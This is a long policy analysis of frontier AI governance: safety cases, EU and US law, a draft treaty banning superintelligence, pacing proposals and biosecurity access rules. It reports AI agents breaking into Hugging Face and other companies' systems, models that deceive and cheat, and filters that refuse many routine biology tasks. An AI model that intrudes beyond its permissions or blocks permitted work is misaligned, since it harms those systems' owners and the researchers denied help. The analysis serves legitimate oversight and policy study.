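On 28 September OpenAI proposed that companies should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets the "safety case" as the eventual standard. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI wants to apply safety cases earlier, to training, and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

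Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training team must explain how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. A colleague outside the team then writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, and the team must answer it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The board's safety committee and auditors also get access. If staff don't respond to a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.

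The dissenting report is a good idea because it gives someone the job of finding reasons to stop. The vetoes may add less than they seem to because, like majority voting, they work poorly when people tend to make the same mistakes. These leaders probably rely on the same tests and feel the same pressure to keep up with competitors. At least one veto should belong to someone who doesn't work for the company.

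The guidelines cover RL training but not deployment, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they also don't cover pre-training. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release. Its internal safety group "may" review these decisions but isn't required to.

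Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to other companies on 30 November. They proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross shared capability thresholds, the first of which would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the thresholds or what governments would do. One suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

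### What the law can stop

The European Union's AI Act is the strictest of the main laws, but it focuses on products. It exempts models built only for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must still assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development.

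Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has no explicit power to stop a training run. It could discourage one by threatening to keep the resulting model out of Europe, but that might have little effect on a company that wanted the model mainly for its own research.

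California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives the company frameworks some legal force. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November.

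New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publication and reporting duties. Neither state requires a company to get approval before training a model or sets a level of risk at which training must stop.

Like the laws, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on release. OpenAI wrote it to meet the Californian and European rules, and it applies to released models and only in some cases to models in internal use. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. One of OpenAI's own rules held back Astra's development in August.

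The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less legal force, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor could embarrass a company into pausing a training run but couldn't order it to.

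Amodei now wants much stronger rules. In his November essay, he called for a law that would let regulators block the training or internal use of a model if they judged the risk unacceptable. He argued that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because a single company that ignores them can endanger the public.

### How this differs from biology

| | University virologist in the United States | Company training a frontier model |
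|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually a public funder | Investors and customers |
| Who reviews risky work first | University committee and funder, plus an independent panel once the government sets it up | The company's own staff |
| What a serious violation can cost | Up to five years without federal life sciences money | Mostly fines and a damaged reputation |
| What the deciders gain if work proceeds | Usually no direct profit | Revenue, and often a rise in the value of their own shares |

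Biology has conflicts of interest too. Funding agencies used to screen their own projects, and universities earn money from their scientists' grants. But the leaders of an AI company can become much richer if its next model sells, whereas NIH doesn't make a profit when a flu study goes ahead.

Even an honest executive may weigh the risks differently from the public, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a training run would earn a company $10 billion and bring the public another $10 billion in benefits, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the world would be $30 billion better off without the run. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, so a board that cared only about shareholders would approve the run for an expected gain of $9 billion.

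A collective pause is also harder without a common funder, because no single investor or customer has the power over every leading AI company that the White House had over federally funded flu research in 2014. But few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator with the legal power to act would have far fewer companies to monitor than the agencies that oversee thousands of biology laboratories.

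The companies' best answer is that they know their systems better than anyone else. The technology changes so fast that a fixed rule may soon require the wrong tests. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it said its most accurate tests changed too often for even its own board to approve them in advance. It later stopped specifying detailed safeguards for future models because it found such lists too rigid. Critics of list-based biosafety law had made a similar argument about lists of pathogens. OpenAI's researchers caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it.

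This is a good reason to have company experts write the safety case, but a poor reason to let only them judge it. Companies aren't always the first to know what their systems have done. Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Companies also don't always tell the public what they know. Google didn't disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems until a newspaper asked. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must make a safety argument and whether that argument is good enough.

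## Should research toward superintelligence be forbidden?

Some people think no AI company can yet write a good enough safety argument for its most ambitious research, no matter who judges it. They want governments to forbid work that leads toward superintelligence, which roughly means AI far better than people at almost all mental tasks. Others, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, would let the work continue at a slower pace that companies and governments agree on. President Trump and some people in the industry oppose slowing it at all.

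### What a ban would cover

A law against superintelligence has to define something that nobody has built. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, draft a treaty. They define superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can safely test a model for that ability, so the treaty relies on limits that inspectors can measure. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the treaty's members must assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence.

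Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar chose a broader definition for the bill they announced in September 2026. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower version, which requires the AI to exceed human performance in most domains. A prosecutor could argue that some models on sale today already match people at a broad range of tasks, so the word "match" might extend the ban from future technology to existing products.

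The proposals also address automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train new AI. Companies already automate some of this work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* describes full recursive self-improvement as AI creating its own successors almost entirely by itself. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon. The fear is that AI would then improve faster than people could study it.

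### The call for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in a newsletter. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that it calls for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that many of the same people requested in 2023.

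Both conditions have to hold, so experts couldn't lift the ban over the public's objections. But the statement doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus or how much public support is enough. The 2015 summit on editing human embryos had the same problem, and He Jiankui went ahead without any consensus three years later. Public support for waiting seems strong. In a poll quoted in a comment on plex's (2025) forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, and only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. People who support waiting in a poll may still object when a ban takes away something they use.

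The Sanders–Casar bill would make the American ban permanent. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote safety rules, and people who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it was unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Democrats' victory in the November midterms improves the chances of some AI law, though Trump can still veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce their bill when the new Congress meets in January.

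### A draft treaty

An American ban wouldn't bind other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore propose a treaty led by the United States and China, with sanctions and other pressure on countries that refuse to join. The halt could last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a long record of success in alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

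The draft would limit the total number of calculations (FLOP) in a training run, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Many existing models exceed that limit, and developers have released some for anyone to download, so the draft would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site.

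Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster could perform about 1.6 × 10^16 a second. Dividing each limit by that speed gives the time the cluster would need to reach it.

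| Size of training run | Treatment under the draft | Time at full use | Time at half use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring and approval start | 7 days | 15 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Upper limit for further training of existing models | 73 days | 5 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Upper limit for new models | 2 years | 4 years |
| About 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4 | Forbidden | 40 years | 80 years |

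GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have exceeded the upper limit by a factor of about 20. The draft would therefore forbid companies from repeating what OpenAI did then, though they could keep using the models they already had.

The times in the table are reassuring only if small clusters stay separate. A hundred of them working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, if delays in the connections between sites didn't slow the work. They would cost about $50 million, which many companies and every large government could afford. The draft forbids linking them this way, and inspectors would have to watch chip sales to catch anyone who tried.

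Limits on computation don't stop people from finding better ways to use it, so Article VIII restricts research as well. A technical body classifies restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions should be narrow and should spare specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could immediately move the line between permitted and forbidden research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would be the only members of the Council at first, and each could veto any decision of the technical body. Other countries could join the Council's discussions by invitation but couldn't vote.

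These vetoes make the rules hard to tighten or loosen. If someone found a much cheaper way to train AI, the Director-General could forbid work on it for a month, but then either government could let the ban lapse. Either government could also keep harmless research forbidden because its own scientists were behind in that field.

### The case for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asked the US government to support international work on the technical and regulatory tools countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

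In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi strongly supports the letter and reads it as a request to prepare tools for later use. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories thought the world lacked the means to control the pace of the whole industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that each company thinks it would lose too much by slowing down alone.

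In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, then having companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

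Amodei expects the extra time to be useful because researchers can now study models that act, deceive and cheat. He thinks alignment research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained even a year or two before models became critically dangerous. He doesn't estimate how much safer each extra month would make the world, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so well. OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the plan. Elon Musk also endorsed it but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back capabilities from the public would do little about the dangers Amodei described, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing.

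*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law. Its most novel element would require a company that trains a powerful new model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a more capable one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this limit on AI that builds AI to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety work.

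The comparison is apt because the wait would slow development much more if AI sped up the building of new models. If a company takes six months to build each new model, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to nine months at most, and less if the company keeps working with its older models. If AI could build its successor in two weeks, the same wait would cut the number of generations in a year from 26 to three or four. Each of those generations could still be a large and dangerous step. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from its current speed, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

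Other critics doubt that the law would be as strong as the essay proposes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law and policy, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals. But he said Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that he will make passing such a law one of his top priorities. The bills Anthropic supports next year will be the easiest way to judge his sincerity.

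### The case against any brake

Trump told the United Nations in September that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said. In the same speech he announced that his administration would use "super intelligence" as its name for artificial intelligence in general. So although his remark sounds like a direct reply to the Statement on Superintelligence, he was rejecting limits on AI as a whole, and may not have meant the word in the Statement's stronger sense. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump's reason is that "whoever wins AI wins".

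The fear of losing to China is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, and Scher and colleagues accept it, but it is a weaker argument against a short delay. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies took nine months over each model instead of six, while Chinese companies kept their old pace, the Americans would lose about four months a year. At that rate, a lead of six to 12 months would last between 18 months and three years. Amodei would try to extend it with tighter chip export controls and better protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

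But those figures are based on the assumption that people still do much of the work. If AI could build its successor in two weeks, a country that made its companies wait 90 days could lose its lead in a few months. So keeping the speed limit would set the country back most when the limit was most needed. For the limit to be safe at that stage, it would probably have to apply to China too.

The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, as quoted by Alberto, called the plan in Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei proposed a slowdown together with tighter chip controls against China. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of giving each other's inspectors access to their data centres.

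Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator. He points out that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but offers no way to align the officials who would control it. Expensive rules would also favour companies that can afford many lawyers. His company might benefit from fewer rules, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

Other researchers doubt that present methods can ever lead to superintelligence. If they are right, a ban would prevent no catastrophe and would give up the medical and scientific advances that large models might bring. Scher and colleagues answer that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that no other industry would accept such a risk, though the 10% figure is a summary of opinions and not a measurement.

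Whether a ban is justified depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to cause human extinction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year and a ban would delay it by ten years. The delay would lead to 100 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so even counting only people alive today, the ban would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. On these numbers, someone who puts the risk at 10% should favour a ban that removes more than an eighth of it, while someone who puts the risk at 1% should oppose even a ban that eliminates it.

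The option of slowing down complicates this choice. If a slower pace alone could cut the risk from 10% to 1%, a ban could reduce it by at most one more percentage point, which wouldn't justify another ten years' delay. Amodei's position depends on something like this, since he argues that careful developers can make the danger very small.

### Checking that people obey

Chips are easier to monitor than ideas because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, and large data centres are hard to hide. Under their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, satellite images, intelligence and on-site inspections. They accept that these measures wouldn't stop a government from openly breaking the treaty, so the draft also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt that government's project.

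To enforce the research ban, governments would interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That reasoning is weaker now than it was in 2025. The draft lets people keep using existing models, and a company could set thousands of copies of one to work on better training methods. Governments could not rely on interviewing the copies or on the copies reporting the company. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive inspections.

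A waiting period would be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to know which model had contributed to a piece of research and whether work that a company labelled as safety research really was. Outside evaluators with access to the company's systems could check some of this. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting in June on a proposal for AI oversight, pointed out that nobody had yet developed metrics for recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Without them, a law could require an evaluator to be present but couldn't specify what result should stop the work.

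Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, think this means any attempt to approve models one at a time will fail. They argue that companies would continue dangerous work, but with official approval. This is a strong objection to letting the same tests decide everything, but a weaker one to a fixed waiting period, which applies whatever the tests find.

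In September members of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked AI companies to negotiate a common pace themselves and have outsiders verify it. That could happen faster than a treaty. But a company that doubts its rivals will comply has little reason to slow down first, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Without any limit on development, there would be no compliance to verify, but governments would still want to know how close their rivals were to superintelligence and would have fewer ways to find out.

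### Better algorithms

Any limit on computation becomes weaker as researchers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP now would need only 10^22 in about four years, and sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in a week.

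This is why Scher and colleagues want to forbid research, though they say such bans are normally a bad idea. If the ban slowed the improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the same hundredfold reduction would take about 11 years instead of four. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold, a gain that would take nearly two years at the usual rate. A secret discovery of that size could make the treaty's limits much too loose before anyone noticed.

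The open release of powerful models is a further problem, because someone could download one and improve it instead of training a new model from scratch. The draft's 10^23 limit is meant to prevent large improvements, but 16 chips running at full capacity could reach it in 73 days. If researchers found a way to make a model much more capable with less training than that, the treaty would have to cover clusters small enough for an individual to own. Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor home computers, and doubt that governments could.

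A waiting period doesn't depend on a FLOP count, so better algorithms undermine it less directly than they undermine a compute limit. But they let more companies build powerful models, and the law would have to cover all of those companies. Without any restrictions, the number of capable developers would grow fastest, so a government that later decided to restrict the research would have the most developers to find and persuade.

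### Power in the controlling body

The draft treaty would give two governments broad power over a widely used technology. Their inspectors could refuse a training run in a third country without having to convince an independent judge. Officials would track chips and the scientists who might do forbidden research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers and suggest keeping them narrow and making their use public.

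Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer to anyone who trusts companies more than governments. It also applies to Le Pogam's objection, since unaligned officials are a danger, but an executive with a superintelligence would have more power than a regulator who could only forbid research.

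The reply is less convincing about what happens when the ban ends. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it is a globally monitored project to develop AI carefully. Whoever ran that project might control the first superintelligence, and the United States and China would probably have the most say in choosing who ran it. The treaty would postpone the problem of concentrated power without removing it, though the delay might allow time to design better controls.

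Amodei's law would give less power to the regulator, which could delay or block particular models but wouldn't own the chips or approve every medium-sized training run. The greater worry with this law is that the largest companies would shape the rules, because they employ most of the experts and some have already offered drafts.

### Safety research

Research on making AI safe often requires studying capable AI. For this reason, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He writes that studying alignment in the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

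Under a ban, scientists could still do safety research on every existing model, and the draft lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the upper limit. They would lose the chance to see how the next generation of models goes wrong. The restrictions could also impede research that improves both safety and capability. For example, a better method for making a model follow instructions usually makes it more useful as well, so a cautious official might classify it as progress toward superintelligence.

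Some researchers hope that AI will solve alignment, which would require models more capable than today's. Scher and colleagues think this is too risky to rely on. Any model able to solve alignment may already be dangerous. A slower pace is partly a bet that there is a range of capability in which models can solve the problem and are still safe. No one has shown that this range exists, or that companies would recognise its upper end in time to stop.

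Amodei's remark about 2023 also makes it harder for him to reject a pause now. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If that is true, researchers could learn from them for years without building anything stronger. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, he disagrees with supporters of a ban mostly about China. Otherwise, they disagree about whether anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely, and thezvi complains that Amodei's essay doesn't explain why he thinks anyone does.

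## Who should get AI that can help with dangerous biology?

A ban on superintelligence would still let people use today's AI models, some of which contain a great deal of information about biology. The same model can help a student fix a failed experiment, help a company design a vaccine, or give someone part of what they need to make a weapon. The US policy on dangerous research mostly exempts purely computational work, so most of the limits come from the people who build the models and hold the data.

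There are three ways to limit access: keeping some data away from people who train models, choosing who may use a specialised biological model, and making a general AI system such as Claude or ChatGPT refuse certain questions.

### Training data

Some biological models learn from DNA or proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Anyone can download one of them, Evo 2, which learned from DNA across all the main branches of life. Its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. As a result, the model was poor at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect people.

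But anyone who downloads Evo 2 can also train it further. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe a test in which some of them gave the model extra training on human viruses. Afterwards it was better at predicting both other human viral sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* similarly concludes that harmful knowledge may persist in such models despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

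The tests suggest that leaving out data is a weak safeguard against a skilled user when the model is open and the missing data is public, though predicting sequences better is still far from making a dangerous virus.

Evo 2's developers also had to decide for themselves what to leave out. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, said that developers had no expert-backed guidance and were making "their best guess", according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. Bloomfield and colleagues, who also made their case in *Science* in February 2026, propose replacing this guesswork with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

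| Level | What it holds | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None required |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | Data on how animal viruses cross between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Proof of identity |
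| BDL-3 | Data on what makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure environment with the strictest monitoring |

In a secure environment of this kind, researchers run their software where the data is kept, and only checked results can leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. Training a large AI model in such an environment would take far more computing power than these studies do, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

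Even a plant scientist who sequenced a new tomato virus would produce BDL-1 data, and whoever stored it would have to check who downloaded it. The proposal would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data quickly can then save many lives.

The upper levels mostly cover measurements of how viruses behave. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model can't easily work out from a genome alone how well a virus spreads or how sick it makes people. They admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If those models keep improving, sequence data may need stricter controls than those at BDL-1.

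### Who would classify the data

Under the proposal, the scientist planning an experiment would classify the data before collecting any. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and a new Pathogen Data Board would review the most worrying experiments. Congress would create the Board, whose members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

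Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules because American policy has often relied on people without the right expertise to apply vague standards. Their example is the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which appeared in the earlier rules on risky research and which GAO also criticised. A rule that specified the family of virus, the kind of measurement and the amount of data would leave less room for argument. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply it to all scientists, because rules tied to funding don't cover private research. The argument for including private research is stronger for data than for most laboratory work, since a dataset posted by a private company is just as useful to a stranger as one from a university.

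The proposal doesn't yet meet its own standard. Its definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all start with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something, wording that Bloomfield and colleagues object to elsewhere. They expect the Board to turn the definitions into precise lists, but those lists, like the select agent list, could miss new dangers.

The rules would also cover only new data. The human viral sequences that restored some of Evo 2's abilities already exist, so they would stay public. The proposal can't make today's open models safe, but it could keep the next large set of measurements from improving them. That may be worth doing, because good biological data takes money and expertise to produce, while software and computing power are easy to get. It would require cooperation from other countries, because people can download a dataset no matter which country it was posted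 in.

### Specialised models

In January 2026, NTI, the nonprofit that wrote about the horsepox case, published a plan for managing access to specialised biological AI models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts the models into four levels of risk. Access depends on a model's risk level and on whether a user wants to download it or only send it requests online.

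| Risk level | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learned from many kinds of organism, with no laboratory tests of its results | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | The same, if they also have a reason to use it | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
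| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested against new experiments | The same, if they also have a specific project that needs it | Identified users who also have a reason to use it |

Online access is less risky because the developer keeps the model and can watch for strange patterns of use, refuse a request or close an account. Someone who has downloaded the model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. Online access can also help more scientists, since many lack the computers or technical skill to run a large model. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the model.

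The checks get stricter at each level. A registration form and an institutional email address might be enough for the first level. Higher levels could require a video call, a list of publications, grant documents, or a conversation with a colleague who knows the project. Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from companies that sell synthetic DNA, whose checks on risky orders are even stricter.

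Their example of a level 2 model sounds a lot like Evo 2, which anyone can download. The tests of further training make it hard to accept that leaving viruses out of its training data brought Evo 2 down to level 1, as its developers might argue, but the framework has no agreed way to settle the question. Carter and Butchello say that a proper assessment takes biosecurity expertise that many developers don't have.

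Such checks would work well for stopping a stranger with no scientific background but poorly for judging whether a real scientist's project is wise. The horsepox team had all its approvals and could probably have passed the level 4 checks. A reviewer would have to ask whether the project was worth doing, not just whether the applicants were who they claimed to be.

### Who gets left out

The checks also shut out people who should have access. Carter and Butchello write that measures of legitimacy often favour users at rich, established institutions. A scientist at a new laboratory in a poor country may have few publications, no large grant and an email address that the reviewer doesn't recognise. She may also work much closer to the next outbreak than the reviewer. Carter and Butchello's interviewees suggested flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and human reviewers instead of automatic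 checks.

Each of these remedies puts a burden on the developer. An academic group that has built a useful model may have nobody to read applications, and the student who set up the system may leave. Shared platforms would help if someone paid for them.

OpenAI runs a trusted-access programme for biology. The science newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reported that the company was giving its model GPT-Rosalind to biodefence partners. Starting with partners makes sense because they work on defences and are few enough for OpenAI to check carefully. But requiring a partnership would exclude independent researchers and small laboratories with no relationship to the company, however good their work. It would also let one company choose which defenders get the best tools.

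Anthropic also blocks users in some regions from its models. A location rule is easy to write, but it blocks every vaccine researcher in those regions as if each were a possible threat.

### Refusals by general AI systems

When someone sends a request to a general AI system, the company can run a filter that blocks it before the model sees it, or the model can read the request and decline. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 with a very broad filter that blocked almost all biology questions, so that people could use the model for other work while the company dealt with the risk. Anthropic said it blocked so much because sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

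*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems tell routine biology tasks from hazardous ones. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 made-up tasks that hide a hazard. One routine task asks for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might want. One hidden-hazard task asks for help producing a protein that can be recognized as a toxin only by examining the attached file.

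They tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, most of them in more than one piece of software for running AI agents, for a total of 16 combinations. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hidden hazards.

A filter like that is a poor choice if most users are honest. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and that a filter blocks 60% of the dangerous requests and 70% of the legitimate ones. It would stop 60 dangerous requests and about 700,000 legitimate ones, or nearly 12,000 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. A filter that blocked 95% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the legitimate ones would block about 210 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. Blocking fewer legitimate requests can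 therefore matter more than catching a few more dangerous ones.

The combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hidden hazards, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters react to surface wording, such as "pathogen", rather than to the biology. The filters caused most of the refusals. For example, they blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

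The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Only four companies were involved, and half of the 16 combinations used Anthropic's models, so the correlation may mostly reflect that some companies are stricter than others about everything. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence for the paper's explanation.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the systems to judge each task instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% before. The researchers consider this a promising but preliminary sign that reasoning helps. However, GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks rose from about 4% to 20% in the same test, so some of the improvement may come from the model flagging more tasks of every kind when told to look for danger.

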